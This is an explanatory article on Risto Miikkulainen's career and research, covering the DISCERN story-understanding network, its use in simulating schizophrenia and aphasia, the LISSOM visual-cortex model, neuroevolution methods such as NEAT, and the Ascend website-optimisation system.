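# Risto Miikkulainen: His Career and Research from Helsinki to UT Austin and Cognizant AI Lab

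## Education in Helsinki and Los Angeles, and a neural network that read stories

Risto Miikkulainen (born in Helsinki in 1961) is a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and vice president of AI research at Cognizant AI Lab, a research group within the IT services company Cognizant. He works on neural networks and evolutionary computation, which both borrow ideas from biology. He has used them to model how the brain handles language and vision and to build systems that learn to act and make decisions. The university credits him with more than 550 publications on its page *Risto Miikkulainen*.

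He studied applied mathematics in Helsinki and then moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he wrote his dissertation under the AI researcher Michael Dyer. Miikkulainen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) gives these dates:

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1986 | M.S. in Engineering, Helsinki University of Technology (now Aalto University) |
| 1990 | Ph.D. in computer science, UCLA |
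| 1990–1996 | Assistant professor, University of Texas at Austin |
| 1996–2002 | Associate professor, University of Texas at Austin |
| Since 2002 | Professor, University of Texas at Austin |
| 2015–2018 | Sentient Technologies: fellow, then vice president of research (2017) and chief technology officer (2018) |
| 2018–2023 | Associate vice president of evolutionary AI, Cognizant |
| Since 2024 | Vice president of AI research, Cognizant AI Lab |

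Finnish funders helped pay for Miikkulainen's years in Los Angeles. The Academy of Finland gave him $34,000 between January 1987 and August 1990 for "Neural Network Models of Natural Language Processing", and private foundations, including the Emil Aaltonen, Alfred Kordelin and Wihuri foundations, gave him fellowships.

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task. The standard training method is backpropagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and passes the error back through the network to correct each weight. A self-organizing map is a sheet of units that learns to place similar inputs near each other without being given correct answers. Both are subsymbolic, meaning they store knowledge as patterns of activity across many units rather than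 as the explicit symbols and rules of a traditional AI program.

Miikkulainen's research in 1990 was on language. In Austin, he later modeled the visual cortex and, with his student Kenneth Stanley, developed NEAT, a method that evolves the structure of neural networks. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones using a score called fitness, and varies and recombines them to produce new candidates. Neuroevolution applies this search to the weights or structure of neural networks. Because testing every candidate in the real world can cost too much, his later work in companies relies on surrogate models, which learn from past data to predict how well a candidate would do.

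### DISCERN

Programs that read stories already existed when Miikkulainen arrived at UCLA. Many of them used scripts, an idea Roger Schank and Robert Abelson set out in 1977. A script is a stereotyped sequence of events, such as a visit to a restaurant, with open slots for the people and things involved. Someone who has flown before expects the boarding pass, the security line and the gate in that order, so a speaker can skip most of these details and the listener will fill them in. There is decent evidence that people organize memory this way. Fidelman, Hoffman and Miikkulainen (2005), in *A Subsymbolic Model of Complex Story Understanding*, cite experiments in which an event's place in a script predicted how well people remembered it, and others in which a sentence's fit with a script predicted how long people took to understand it.

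The early script programs were symbolic. Cullingford's SAM (1978) could handle stories in which several scripts ran at once, and DeJong's FRUMP (1979) skimmed newspaper reports for the facts that filled a script's main slots. Miikkulainen argued in *A PDP Architecture for Processing Sentences with Relative Clauses* (1990) that the drawback of symbolic parsing was having to program every expectation, default and generalization by hand, with specific examples in mind.

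DISCERN, the system in his dissertation and his 1993 book *Subsymbolic Natural Language Processing*, kept the scripts but dropped the handwritten rules. The name stands for Distributed Script Processing and Episodic Memory Network. Miikkulainen (1998), in *Text and Discourse Understanding*, wrote that its first aim was to show that neural networks could support a large language system that performed roughly as well as symbolic ones. He also wanted to explain some features of human cognition by the special properties of such networks. Its high-level plan therefore looks quite conventional, with a lexicon, parsers and a memory, but every part is a neural network.

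The lexicon translates between written words and meanings. It consists of two self-organizing maps with associative connections between them. Miikkulainen (1990) presented this design on its own, under the name DISLEX, in *A Distributed Feature Map Model Of The Lexicon*. One map arranges words by written form, placing BALL near DOLL, and the other arranges them by meaning, placing "predator" near "prey". The meaning of each word is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and every other module uses the same list.

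Parsing has two stages. A sentence parser reads one word at a time and fills in case roles, which record who acted, what the act was, and whom or what it affected. With each new word, it also receives a copy of its own middle layer from the previous step, which serves as a memory of the earlier words. A story parser then reads the parsed sentences the same way and builds one record of the whole story, with the script, the version of the script, and the filler of each slot.

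That record goes into episodic memory, a hierarchy of self-organizing maps that sorts stories from general to specific. In a 1994 review of *Subsymbolic Natural Language Processing*, Bookman gave the example of Bill eating a lobster pizza appetizer at Biba in Boston. The maps classify it first as a restaurant story, then as a fancy-restaurant story, and finally as a story about Bill and his lobster pizza.

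DISCERN reverses this process to produce output. A story generator expands the record into a sequence of sentence representations, and a sentence generator turns each of these into words, choosing at every step the lexicon entry closest to the pattern on its output layer. To answer a question, DISCERN uses the question's content as a partial cue to retrieve the matching trace from episodic memory, then generates an answer from that trace. It can also respond to questions that are ambiguous or rest on a false premise, because a partly wrong cue can still land near the right trace.

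In the three-sentence example that Bookman took from the book, John went to MaMaison, asked the waiter for lobster, and left a big tip. The sentence parser fills in the roles for each sentence, with John as the agent each time. The story parser then has to produce a record that contains more than the text supplied. In the training stories, lobster appears with fancy restaurants and large tips appear with good food, so the record uses the fancy version of the restaurant script, with "good" in the slot for food quality. Eating is part of the script, so a paraphrase can include it even though the text never mentioned that John ate. The record can also be used to answer questions about what he ate and whether it was good.

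### How the words acquired their meanings

The numbers in the lexicon start out random. A procedure called FGREP (Forming Global Representations with Extended backPropagation), probably the most original part of the design, gives them meaning. It extends ordinary backpropagation, which corrects only the weights, by carrying the error one step further back to correct the input as well.

Write *r*ᵢ for the *i*-th number in a word's representation, *w*ᵢⱼ for the weight from input unit *i* to unit *j* in the middle layer, and δⱼ for the error signal that backpropagation has already computed at unit *j*. The error signal at the input unit is then

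δᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ δⱼ

and the word's representation changes by

Δ*r*ᵢ = η δᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The numbers stay between 0 and 1. This is really the usual weight rule in another setting. Backpropagation changes a weight by η times the error signal at its far end times the activity coming in. If one pictures the word as a switch with the value 1, and the numbers *r*ᵢ as the weights that lead out of it, the product reduces to the second formula. Fidelman and colleagues describe FGREP in just these terms, as treating the representations like an extra layer of weights.

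After each cycle, the new numbers for a word replace the old ones in the lexicon, and every module that uses the word then gets the new version, both as input and as the target it has to reproduce. The targets therefore change while the networks learn. The modules train at the same time, each on its own task, and each adjusts a word's numbers to suit that task, so the lexicon holds a compromise among all the word's uses. Words with similar uses acquire similar numbers. No single number has a clear interpretation, such as "edible" or "human".

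Carried far enough, this would make two characters who do the same things in the stories indistinguishable. The remedy was to split a representation into a content part, which FGREP learns, and an identity part, which is unique to each individual. By copying the content part and attaching new identities, the system can add any number of characters who behave alike but remain distinct.

Large language models (LLMs), the networks trained to predict text that underlie current chatbots and agents, also learn their word representations by backpropagation. They use far more text and are trained for a different task, but DISCERN already applied the same principle, that a word's meaning comes from its use.

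### What it could do, and where it stopped

The 1990 paper on relative clauses describes a smaller system related to DISCERN. Its four FGREP networks, connected in a chain, read sentences such as "The woman, who helped the girl, who the boy hit, blamed the man" and wrote them out again, either in the original form or as three simple sentences. The vocabulary had three verbs and four nouns. Miikkulainen generated 388 sentences from 17 templates and ran the simulations on a Cray supercomputer in San Diego. The network that assigned case roles within each clause got every word right, and the one that reconstructed the nested clauses got 98 percent right. All 388 sentences were used in training, so these scores are for material the networks had already seen. The paper states that it did not study generalization.

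DISCERN covered three scripts, each with three versions, or tracks. The restaurant script had fancy-food, coffee-shop and fast-food tracks. DISCERN's mistakes were perhaps as interesting as its successes. A slight disturbance on the map of written forms activates a neighboring word, causing a dyslexic kind of error such as reading BALL as DOLL. The same disturbance on the map of meanings produces a word with a related meaning, an error some people with brain damage also make. Episodic memory favors recent stories over similar older ones, and confuses stories when it is too full. These errors follow from storing similar things close together and were not programmed in. A symbolic program with a table of words would not be particularly prone to them.

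Bookman, then a researcher at Sun Microsystems, thought the book outstanding and the system a vast improvement on Schank's script theory. His first doubt was about the inference that a restaurant is fancy because a customer orders lobster, which plenty of ordinary restaurants serve. This objection applies more to the training stories than to the mechanism, since a network that had seen lobster in all sorts of restaurants would have learned a weaker association.

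Bookman's second, more fundamental doubt is about how the network fills an open slot with an average of the alternatives. In the relative-clause system, for example, the verb slot after "The woman" holds a blend of "helped" and "blamed", the two verbs that could follow. Blending two patterns is a sensible way to represent an expectation, but a blend of several hundred may not resemble any word, and memory retrieval also depends on such patterns. With thousands of different stories, he wrote, "I can see where this mechanism will certainly fail". He added that networks of this type generalize well to situations like those in training but poorly to exceptions and novelties, which excludes texts with little regularity to learn. He wondered whether it might help to give the networks some handcrafted linguistic knowledge first.

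By Miikkulainen's own account, every story DISCERN handled had to fit one of nine structures, and only the fillers could vary. He and his coauthors wrote in 2005 that a story consisting of a single script is "by definition not worth telling". People tell stories about what happened on a flight, and the flight itself is only the setting. SAM, a symbolic program, had handled several interacting scripts in 1978. Unlike the symbolic programs, DISCERN learned from examples, but it covered a narrower range of stories.

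The 2005 model partly overcame the earlier setback. Fidelman and colleagues added a network that compresses a list of scripts of any length into a fixed-size pattern, working backward from the last script to the first. They also gave each story a positive, neutral or negative emotional tone. Two of their stories open with the same flight to Chicago, after which Bob plants a bomb at the airport in one and John meets Mary in the other. The model can't tell from the shared opening which continuation comes next, so it uses the rest of the stored pattern, including the emotion, to pick the right one. It kept the stories apart, though on a small corpus that the researchers had designed by hand.

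### Simulated patients

Ralph Hoffman, who co-wrote that paper, was a psychiatrist at Yale, and the collaboration had a medical purpose. People with schizophrenia may lose track of a story or hold fixed delusions, and there are several competing theories of why. Researchers can take a network that tells stories, damage it in different ways, and see which damage makes it tell stories as these patients do.

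Miikkulainen, his doctoral student Uli Grasemann and Hoffman's group taught DISCERN a set of simple stories, 28 of them according to Discover magazine. They then simulated eight kinds of neurological dysfunction, the University of Texas at Austin reported, and had the impaired networks retell the stories. In *Evaluating computational models of language disturbance in schizophrenia*, Grasemann, Hoffman and colleagues scored each simulated illness by how closely it matched the story recall of real patients in a parallel clinical study.

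One mechanism, "hyperlearning", fitted best. Grasemann's dissertation, *A computational model of language pathology in schizophrenia* (2010), defines it as overly intense memory consolidation. Hyperlearning produced convincing imitations of both delusions and derailed speech. The idea is that a brain that cannot forget or ignore enough starts to connect things that do not belong together. In the network, characters from one story turned up in another. Hoffman, Grasemann and colleagues concluded in *Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia* (2011) that a process of this kind mixes and corrupts memories of stories as they enter long-term storage, producing fixed delusional narratives.

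Miikkulainen told The Chronicle of Higher Education, for *Researchers at U. of Texas and Yale Use Computers to Simulate Schizophrenia*, that the team had expected excessive pruning of neural connections to be the more likely cause. This slightly strengthens the result, since the researchers were not tuning the model toward a theory they already held. Still, the study ranks only eight mechanisms within one artificial storyteller, so it cannot rule out others or show that the top-ranked one operates in a human brain. According to IEEE Spectrum, in *Schizophrenic computer points to new theory of disease*, Hoffman and Grasemann treated DISCERN as a brainstorming tool and acknowledged that proof could come only from the laboratory or the clinic.

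A second medical project did reach the clinic. It dealt with aphasia, a loss of language ability that usually follows a stroke. Therapists have to choose which language to treat in a bilingual patient, and they often choose the one they speak themselves. Miikkulainen and Grasemann worked with Swathi Kiran of Boston University to develop BiLex, a model clearly derived from the DISCERN lexicon. According to Boston University, BiLex has one self-organizing map for meanings, shared by both languages, and a separate map for the sounds of words in each language.

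The researchers create a "digital twin" by fitting a copy of BiLex to one person's language history and deleting units until its naming errors match that person's impairment. They then retrain it in one language or the other to see which therapy helps more. In *Gaining Insight into Brain Damage and Rehabilitation through Digital Twins*, Miikkulainen and Kiran (2026) contrast the twin with machine learning by gradient descent, including backpropagation, which in their view models aggregate behavior but does not replicate an individual's neural mechanisms.

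The first evidence came from *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models* (Grasemann, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2021), which simulated 13 Spanish-English patients who had already had therapy. The researchers reported in *Bilingual people with language loss due to stroke*, an article in The Conversation, that the model accurately predicted up to 82 percent of the recovery in the treated language and 60 percent in the untreated one.

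Improving outcomes for new patients is much harder than predicting a known outcome for 13 people, so the team set up a randomized trial to find out whether BiLex could do it. *Telerehabilitation for Word Retrieval Deficits in Bilinguals With Aphasia* describes a double-blind phase II trial with 48 Spanish-English bilinguals. One group received therapy in the language that the model recommended, and the other received the same type of therapy in the language that it did not recommend. If the recommendations were right on average, the difference between the groups should have been about as large as the choice of language could make it.

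There was no significant difference. The trial article, listed as in press in Miikkulainen's curriculum vitae of May 16, 2026, has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Galvin reports in *BU Researchers Use "Digital Twins" to Predict Language Recovery After Stroke* that all participants improved with therapy and that the overall result surprised the researchers. Kiran said in Boston University's *How AI is unlocking new paths to recovery for bilingual aphasia patients* that once the researchers sorted patients into smaller groups by language history or aphasia severity, the simulations accurately captured the differences between people.

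That may well be true and useful to know, but the trial was designed to test whether patients do better when the therapist follows the model. Dividing 48 people into subgroups also leaves few in each, and a pattern found after the main comparison failed needs a new trial to confirm it. Miikkulainen and Kiran called the approach "promising in an actual clinical trial", which is a generous reading of a null result. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health funds further work until August 2028, which extends the models from stroke to neurodegenerative disease.

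## Professor in Austin: models of the visual cortex, evolved neural networks and doctoral students

In DISCERN, self-organizing maps were a convenient way to store words and stories. The maps were inspired by the brain, where sheets of neurons arrange themselves so that neighbors respond to similar things. In Austin, Miikkulainen began to model a well-studied example, the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. His group also began to evolve neural networks for control tasks, in which nobody can supply the correct answer at each step. Doctoral students built most of the systems in both lines of work.

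### LISSOM, a visual cortex that organizes itself

A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and usually prefers edges at a particular angle. The preferred angle changes smoothly from neuron to neuron across V1, except at fractures, where it jumps, and at pinwheels, points around which all the angles appear in turn. V1 neurons also have sideways connections to one another, and the long ones mostly link neurons that prefer similar angles.

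Miikkulainen and his doctoral student Joseph Sirosh developed LISSOM (Laterally Interconnected Synergetically Self-Organizing Map) to explain how this arrangement arises. Nearly all earlier models had fixed, uniform sideways connections, partly because simulating each connection separately takes a lot of computing power. LISSOM learns its sideways connections at the same time as the connections from the eye. *Computational Maps in the Visual Cortex* (Miikkulainen, Bednar and colleagues, 2005) describes the model in full.

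Signals in LISSOM pass from a simulated retina through a relay layer, which responds to differences in brightness, to a V1 sheet of 142 by 142 units. In the main experiment, the researchers put two blurry, elongated spots on the retina at random positions and angles. The V1 sheet at first responds diffusely, because its input weights are random. Its units then excite their near neighbors and inhibit those farther away, and within a few rounds the activity shrinks to a few compact patches. Only then do the weights change, by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the link between units that are active together:

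*w*ᵢⱼ′ = (*w*ᵢⱼ + α *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ) / Σₖ (*w*ₖⱼ + α *x*ₖ *y*ⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are their activities, and α is the learning rate. The division keeps the total weight constant, so one connection can grow only if others shrink. The same rule applies to the input connections and to the excitatory and inhibitory sideways connections.

In *Rapid Long-Range Disynaptic Inhibition Explains the Formation of Cortical Orientation Maps* (2017), Ján Antolík, a neuroscientist who has worked on later versions of the model, explains why this produces a map. The first patches of activity form more or less at random. The units in a patch shift their weights slightly toward the current input pattern, so they respond a little more strongly the next time a similar one appears. Competition magnifies that small advantage. Neighboring units are repeatedly active together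 and come to prefer similar angles, while units farther away specialize in others. After 10,000 inputs, LISSOM's map had the pinwheels, fractures and regular spacing found in animals' maps.

The sideways connections develop through the same process. A long edge activates units that prefer its angle and lie along its length, so the links between those units grow stronger. The researchers removed the weakest links, and the long-range connections that remained were patchy and stretched along each unit's preferred angle. Neuroscientists independently found the same pattern in the cortex of the tree shrew. The Austin group also predicted what the connections would look like at pinwheels and fractures, where nobody had yet examined them in animals when the book appeared.

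Miikkulainen and colleagues argued that cortical maps are a systematic way of representing visual input. The rival view was that the maps are by-products of wiring, and other modelers had produced stripes like those in the maps just by filtering random noise. The group's best evidence is probably an experiment with two simulated retinas. When the retinas received unrelated images, as in a cross-eyed animal, the regions of V1 that favored one eye became wider and more sharply separated, and the sideways connections stayed within regions for the same eye. Cats raised with crossed eyes show the same changes. This is good evidence that visual input shapes the maps, though not that an animal sees better because of them.

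### A test against human perception

After staring at tilted lines for a while, people misjudge the angle of the next lines they see. When the two angles differ only slightly, the new lines seem to tilt farther away from the old ones, which psychologists call the direct tilt aftereffect. When the difference is large, the new lines seem to tilt slightly toward the old ones, which is the indirect effect. In *Tilt Aftereffects in a Self-Organizing Model of the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bednar and Miikkulainen (2000) asked whether the learning that builds the model's cortical map could also cause these errors in an adult. The work grew out of James Bednar's 1997 master's thesis.

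They let a fully developed network keep learning, and calculated the perceived angle as the average of the angles its active units preferred. While a vertical line is on the retina, units that prefer nearly vertical lines are active together, so the inhibitory links among them grow stronger. A line tilted ten degrees then activates units that prefer angles on both sides of ten degrees, but the ones nearer vertical now inhibit each other more. The average therefore shifts away from vertical, which is the direct effect.

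The indirect effect occurs because the learning rule keeps the total inhibition each unit receives constant. Units that prefer angles somewhat off vertical now receive more inhibition from the near-vertical units, so they must receive less from units with very different preferences. When a steeply tilted line appears, these intermediate units respond more than before and pull the average toward vertical.

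The network showed both effects. The explanation of the direct effect supports an old conjecture that it comes from changing interactions between neurons that detect edges. The explanation of the indirect effect was new, and Bednar and Miikkulainen presented it as a prediction. The model is appealing because one rule produces both the map and the aftereffects, without an added mechanism for the illusion, but agreement with human errors doesn't prove that the brain uses the same mechanism.

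A more serious difficulty is that LISSOM needs inhibition to reach farther than excitation, whereas Antolík points out that in the cortex excitatory neurons have the long connections and most inhibitory neurons reach only a few hundred micrometers. The usual defense is that an excitatory neuron can excite a distant inhibitory neuron, which then inhibits the cells around it. But an analysis by Muir and Cook implied that if delays were equal everywhere, this two-step inhibition would arrive too late to matter. Antolík used evidence that excitatory signals reach inhibitory neurons unusually fast. With those delays, his simulations produced realistic maps using only short-range inhibition.

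Antolík's result does more to preserve LISSOM's explanation of the maps than its explanation of the aftereffects, because only the connections from the relay layer learn in his simulations, while the aftereffects depend on learning in the inhibitory connections. He used GCAL, a successor to LISSOM that also controls activity differently. Law, Antolik and Bednar showed in *Stable and robust development of orientation maps and receptive fields* (2011) that adjusting for contrast before signals reach V1 and regulating how easily V1 neurons fire lets the map keep its form as it develops, as maps do in ferrets and cats.

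### From SANE to ESP

LISSOM learns from the statistics of its input, without a goal, whereas a robot controller has a goal but often gets only a score at the end of an attempt as feedback. Standard backpropagation does not apply directly because it needs a correct output for comparison, but neuroevolution can train the controller using only the score.

David Moriarty's SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), which he and Miikkulainen published in 1996, evolved single neurons rather than whole networks. The program kept one population of neurons and another of blueprints for combining them into networks. Faustino Gomez's ESP (Enforced Subpopulations) gave each position in the hidden layer, the layer between input and output, its own population of neurons. (Cognizant later used the abbreviation ESP for a different method.)

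Both systems put neurons into slots in a fixed layout. The computer scientist Frédéric Gruau had argued that evolving the layout too would save people from guessing how many hidden units a task needs, and his system, Cellular Encoding, solved the hardest pole-balancing problem of the time. Gomez and Miikkulainen then solved the same problem five times faster with ESP, which restarted with a random number of hidden units whenever it got stuck. This suggested that evolving the layout was not worth the trouble, but in 2002 Miikkulainen and another student, Kenneth Stanley, argued that it was.

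### How NEAT works

Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. A network's topology is its pattern of units and connections.

Combining two networks is hard because they can have the same hidden units in different orders. For example, one parent may list its three units as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. A child that takes its first unit from the second parent and the rest from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. With *n* hidden units there are *n*! equivalent orders, and when networks also differ in size, the genes may not correspond at all.

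A NEAT genome lists a network's units and connections. Each connection gene records where the connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. Mutation can change weights, add a connection, or add a unit in the middle of an existing connection. To add a unit, NEAT switches off the old connection and creates two new ones. The connection into the new unit has weight 1 and the connection out of it has the old weight, so the network's behavior changes only slightly at first.

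The innovation number is a historical marking. Each new connection gets the next number in a count kept for the whole population, and its descendants keep that number. If the same connection arises twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Genes with the same number therefore have the same origin, so the program can line up two genomes without analyzing the networks' structure.

In the example below, units 1 and 2 are inputs, 3 is the output and 4 is a hidden unit. Parent A has the higher fitness.

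| Innovation number | Connection | Parent A | Parent B | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 0.4 (off) | 0.4 (off) | 0.4 (off) |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2, from B |
| 3 | 1 → 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0, from A |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9, from B |
| 5 | 2 → 4 | −0.6 | none | −0.6, from A |
| 6 | 3 → 4 | none | 0.4 | none |

When both parents have a gene, the child gets one parent's version at random. When only one parent has a gene, the child inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one, so the child gets connection 5 but not connection 6. A gene that is off in either parent has a 75 percent chance of being off in the child.

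New structure usually lowers fitness until its weights have had time to adjust, so ordinary selection would remove it too early. NEAT protects it by dividing the population into species, using the distance

δ = *c*₁*E*/*N* + *c*₂*D*/*N* + *c*₃*W̄*

*D* is the number of disjoint genes, which only one genome has but lie within the range of the other's innovation numbers, such as connection 5. *E* is the number of excess genes, which lie beyond that range, such as connection 6. *W̄* is the average difference in weight between matching genes, and *N* is the number of genes in the larger genome (or 1 if both have fewer than 20). The coefficients set how much each term counts.

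In most experiments, *c*₁ and *c*₂ were 1, *c*₃ was 0.4, and genomes counted as compatible if they were within a distance of 3. The parents in the table have one disjoint gene, one excess gene and an average weight difference of 0.4, so δ = 1 + 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.16, and they are compatible. One more unmatched gene would raise the distance to 3.16 and make them incompatible.

NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. A species gets offspring in proportion to the sum of these adjusted scores, which equals its members' average fitness. A species of 50 therefore gets no more offspring than a species of 5 with the same average, so a new design gets several generations to improve before larger species can crowd it out.

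NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units and adds structure by mutation. Earlier methods often started with random structures, many of which contained parts that had never proved useful. Starting small leaves fewer weights to search at every stage. The researchers tested whether NEAT could grow structure when necessary on XOR, a logic problem that requires at least one hidden unit. It succeeded in all 100 runs, but the solutions averaged 2.35 hidden units, so they were not always minimal.

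### Two poles on a cart

The main test was to balance two poles, one meter and ten centimeters long, on a moving cart for 100,000 time steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, the network receives the positions and velocities of the cart and poles. In the harder version it does not receive the velocities, so it needs connections that loop back and give it a memory. Stanley and Miikkulainen compared the average number of networks each method had to test:

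| Method | With velocities | Without velocities |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | 307,200 | not compared |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 80,000 | not compared |
| SANE | 12,600 | not compared |
| Cellular Encoding | not comparable | 840,000 |
| ESP | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 |

The difference between NEAT and ESP on the easier task was not statistically significant. On the harder task, NEAT was five times faster than ESP and 25 times faster than Cellular Encoding, but its controllers did no better from new starting positions. They succeeded from 286 of the 625 positions, compared with 289 for ESP and 300 for Cellular Encoding.

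NEAT also needed fewer tests than ESP because it never had to restart, while ESP restarted about four times per solution. Dividing ESP's total by its roughly five attempts gives about 33,500 tests per attempt, almost exactly NEAT's total. NEAT's advantage was therefore less in learning speed than in not getting stuck, which it probably avoided by evolving species with different structures at the same time. One of its solutions used a single hidden unit, connected to itself, to detect whether the poles were falling toward or away from each other.

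The researchers then removed parts of NEAT and repeated the easier task, which the full method had solved in 3,600 tests. A version whose networks started with ten hidden units and could not grow failed in 80 percent of runs and needed 30,239 tests when it succeeded. Starting with random structures raised the number of tests to 23,033, with 5 percent failures. A version without species needed 25,600 tests and failed in 25 percent of runs. Because it also had to start with random structures, it is more fairly compared with the random-start version than with full NEAT. Species therefore seem to have mattered more for reliability than for speed.

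Removing crossover had the smallest effect, raising the number of tests to 5,557 with no failures. Crossover therefore helped, but only modestly for the feature that historical markings made possible. Fixed layouts can still work, since ESP also used ten hidden units and needed only 3,800 tests.

### Where NEAT fell behind

NEAT worked best on problems that a small network could solve. Its genome has a separate gene for every connection, and evolution has to find every weight by trial and selection. In his dissertation, *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* (2004), Stanley acknowledged the general difficulty that even if some network can solve a hard task, evolution may not find it among so many possible weights. NEAT also did poorly on what Nate Kohl, another of Miikkulainen's doctoral students, called fractured problems, in which the right action changes abruptly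 between similar situations.

Backpropagation scales much better because it corrects each weight individually, whereas a fitness score is a single number for the whole network and does not show which weights are at fault. This difference hardly matters with a few dozen weights but is usually decisive with millions. In 2012, AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training by backpropagation on labeled photographs. Learning from a score had been the main argument for neuroevolution, but within a few years DeepMind was using backpropagation to train networks to play Atari games from the screen image and the score.

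Miikkulainen's later students mostly combined the two approaches, using evolution to make a relatively small number of design choices and backpropagation to set the weights. Jason Liang's 2018 thesis was on evolving the architecture of deep networks. Santiago Gonzalez (2020) evolved loss functions, which measure a network's error in training, and Garrett Bingham (2023) worked on finding better activation functions, which determine how a unit responds to its input.

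NEAT itself remained useful for small networks that had to adapt quickly. In 2005 the group released NERO, a video game in which players trained teams of simulated soldiers by rewarding the behavior they wanted. A real-time version of NEAT evolved the soldiers' networks during play. Stanley, Bobby Bryant and Miikkulainen won a best-paper award for this work at an IEEE games symposium that year.

### Students, textbook and honors

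Miikkulainen's curriculum vitae lists 40 doctoral dissertations that he supervised or co-supervised between 1994 and 2025. These seven students worked on the systems described above:

| Student and year | Thesis title or subject | Associated work | First job listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Sirosh, 1995 | Self-organizing model of the primary visual cortex | LISSOM | HNC Software |
| David Moriarty, 1997 | Symbiotic evolution for sequential decisions | SANE | Apple |
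| Yoonsuck Choe, 2001 | Perceptual grouping in a map of spiking neurons | LISSOM | Assistant professor, Texas A&M |
| James Bednar, 2002 | Self-organization of visual function | LISSOM | Lecturer, University of Edinburgh |
| Faustino Gomez, 2003 | Robust nonlinear control with neuroevolution | ESP | Postdoc, IDSIA, Switzerland |
| Kenneth Stanley, 2004 | Evolution of networks through complexification | NEAT | Assistant professor, University of Central Florida |
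| Bobby Bryant, 2006 | Visibly intelligent behavior in game agents | NERO | Assistant professor, University of Nevada, Reno |

Sirosh, Choe and Bednar wrote the 2005 book with Miikkulainen. Choe studied how the brain groups parts of an image into objects, which the book attributes to neurons firing in synchrony. Bednar, Gomez and Stanley also did postdocs in Austin. Joel Lehman, who was not one of Miikkulainen's doctoral students, was a postdoc there from 2012 to 2014 and then went to the IT University of Copenhagen. In 2012, Miikkulainen and two students, Jacob Schrum and Igor Karpov, won the BotPrize, a contest in which a game-playing program has to pass for a human player.

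Miikkulainen wrote the textbook *Neuroevolution: Harnessing Creativity in AI Agent Design* (2025) with Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang and David Ha. MIT Press published it, and they put a version online with tutorials and exercises. In the same year, Miikkulainen wrote an article for *Science* on what neuroevolution can reveal about computation in biological brains, bringing his two main subjects together.

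The International Society for Artificial Life gave Miikkulainen and Stanley its Outstanding Paper of the Decade award for 2002 to 2012 for the NEAT paper. In 2020, the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society gave Miikkulainen its Evolutionary Computation Pioneer Award, which honors work in the field to which SANE, ESP and NEAT belong. The International Neural Network Society, whose field includes both LISSOM and the evolved networks, gave him its Gabor Award in 2017 and admitted him to its College of Fellows in 2024. He has been a Fellow of the IEEE since 2016 and of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) since 2023.

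## Sentient Technologies and Cognizant AI Lab: from website design to agents built on language models

Much of Miikkulainen's work in industry has been about getting a fitness score when real tests are expensive or impractical. In the simulated pole-balancing experiments in Austin, each failure used only a little computing time, so a method such as NEAT could fail thousands of times. A company that tests designs on its customers loses money on the bad ones, and a government can hardly try out policies at random.

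Miikkulainen joined Sentient Technologies as a fellow in 2015 and became chief technology officer in 2018. Sentient, founded in 2007, built products on evolutionary algorithms and had raised $175 million by 2015, according to Evolv AI, which now owns one of those products.

Sentient then broke up. Cognizant (2019) says it bought "certain assets" in December 2018. These included LEAF, Sentient's evolutionary learning platform (MarTech Series, *Evolv Technologies Raises $10 Million Series A*). Sentient also spun out its investment business and sold Ascend, which improves websites, to a new company, Evolv. Evolv's chief executive said Sentient's focus on research "wasn't the ideal culture" for a software business (MarTech Series, *MarTech Interview with Michael Scharff, Chief Executive Officer, Evolv*).

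Miikkulainen went to Cognizant to work on evolutionary AI, and since 2024 he has been vice president of AI research at Cognizant AI Lab. The lab opened its main research site in San Francisco in March 2024. Babak Hodjat, a co-founder of Sentient, is Cognizant's chief AI officer and comments for the company on the lab's work, as he did when Cognizant (2026) announced that the lab had reached 65 US patents.

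### Ascend: evolving a web page on its visitors

Ascend, on sale since September 2016, is designed to raise a website's conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the owner wants, such as buying something or asking for information. The usual method is A/B testing, which shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the better one. It is slow and easily misses combinations. For example, a green button may work only with a small heading, so testing them separately would not reveal that they work together.

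In *Ascend by Evolv*, Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues describe how the system searches for such combinations. A designer lists the page elements that may change and the permitted values of each. A page's genome contains one choice for each element, such as the heading, button color or order of content. Crossover takes some choices from one page and the rest from another, and mutation changes a choice at random. The first generation consists of copies of the existing page, each with one element changed, because random pages would show too many bad designs to paying customers.

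Ascend measures each page's fitness by showing it to about 2,000 live visitors per generation. It then keeps the better half of the old and new pages and breeds replacements. Conversion rates are noisy at that sample size, so Ascend scores a page by the probability that it beats the original. It also takes the parents' results into account, because if a new page converts 9 percent of its first visitors and its parents converted 6 percent, some of the difference is probably luck.

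In one deployment, in the fall of 2016, Ascend ran on a media site that directs people to online degree programs. Nine page elements with two to nine values each gave 381,024 possible designs. In 60 days, it tested 111 of them, or 0.03 percent, over 599,008 visits. The original page converted 5.61 percent of visitors, and the best evolved page converted 8.22 percent.

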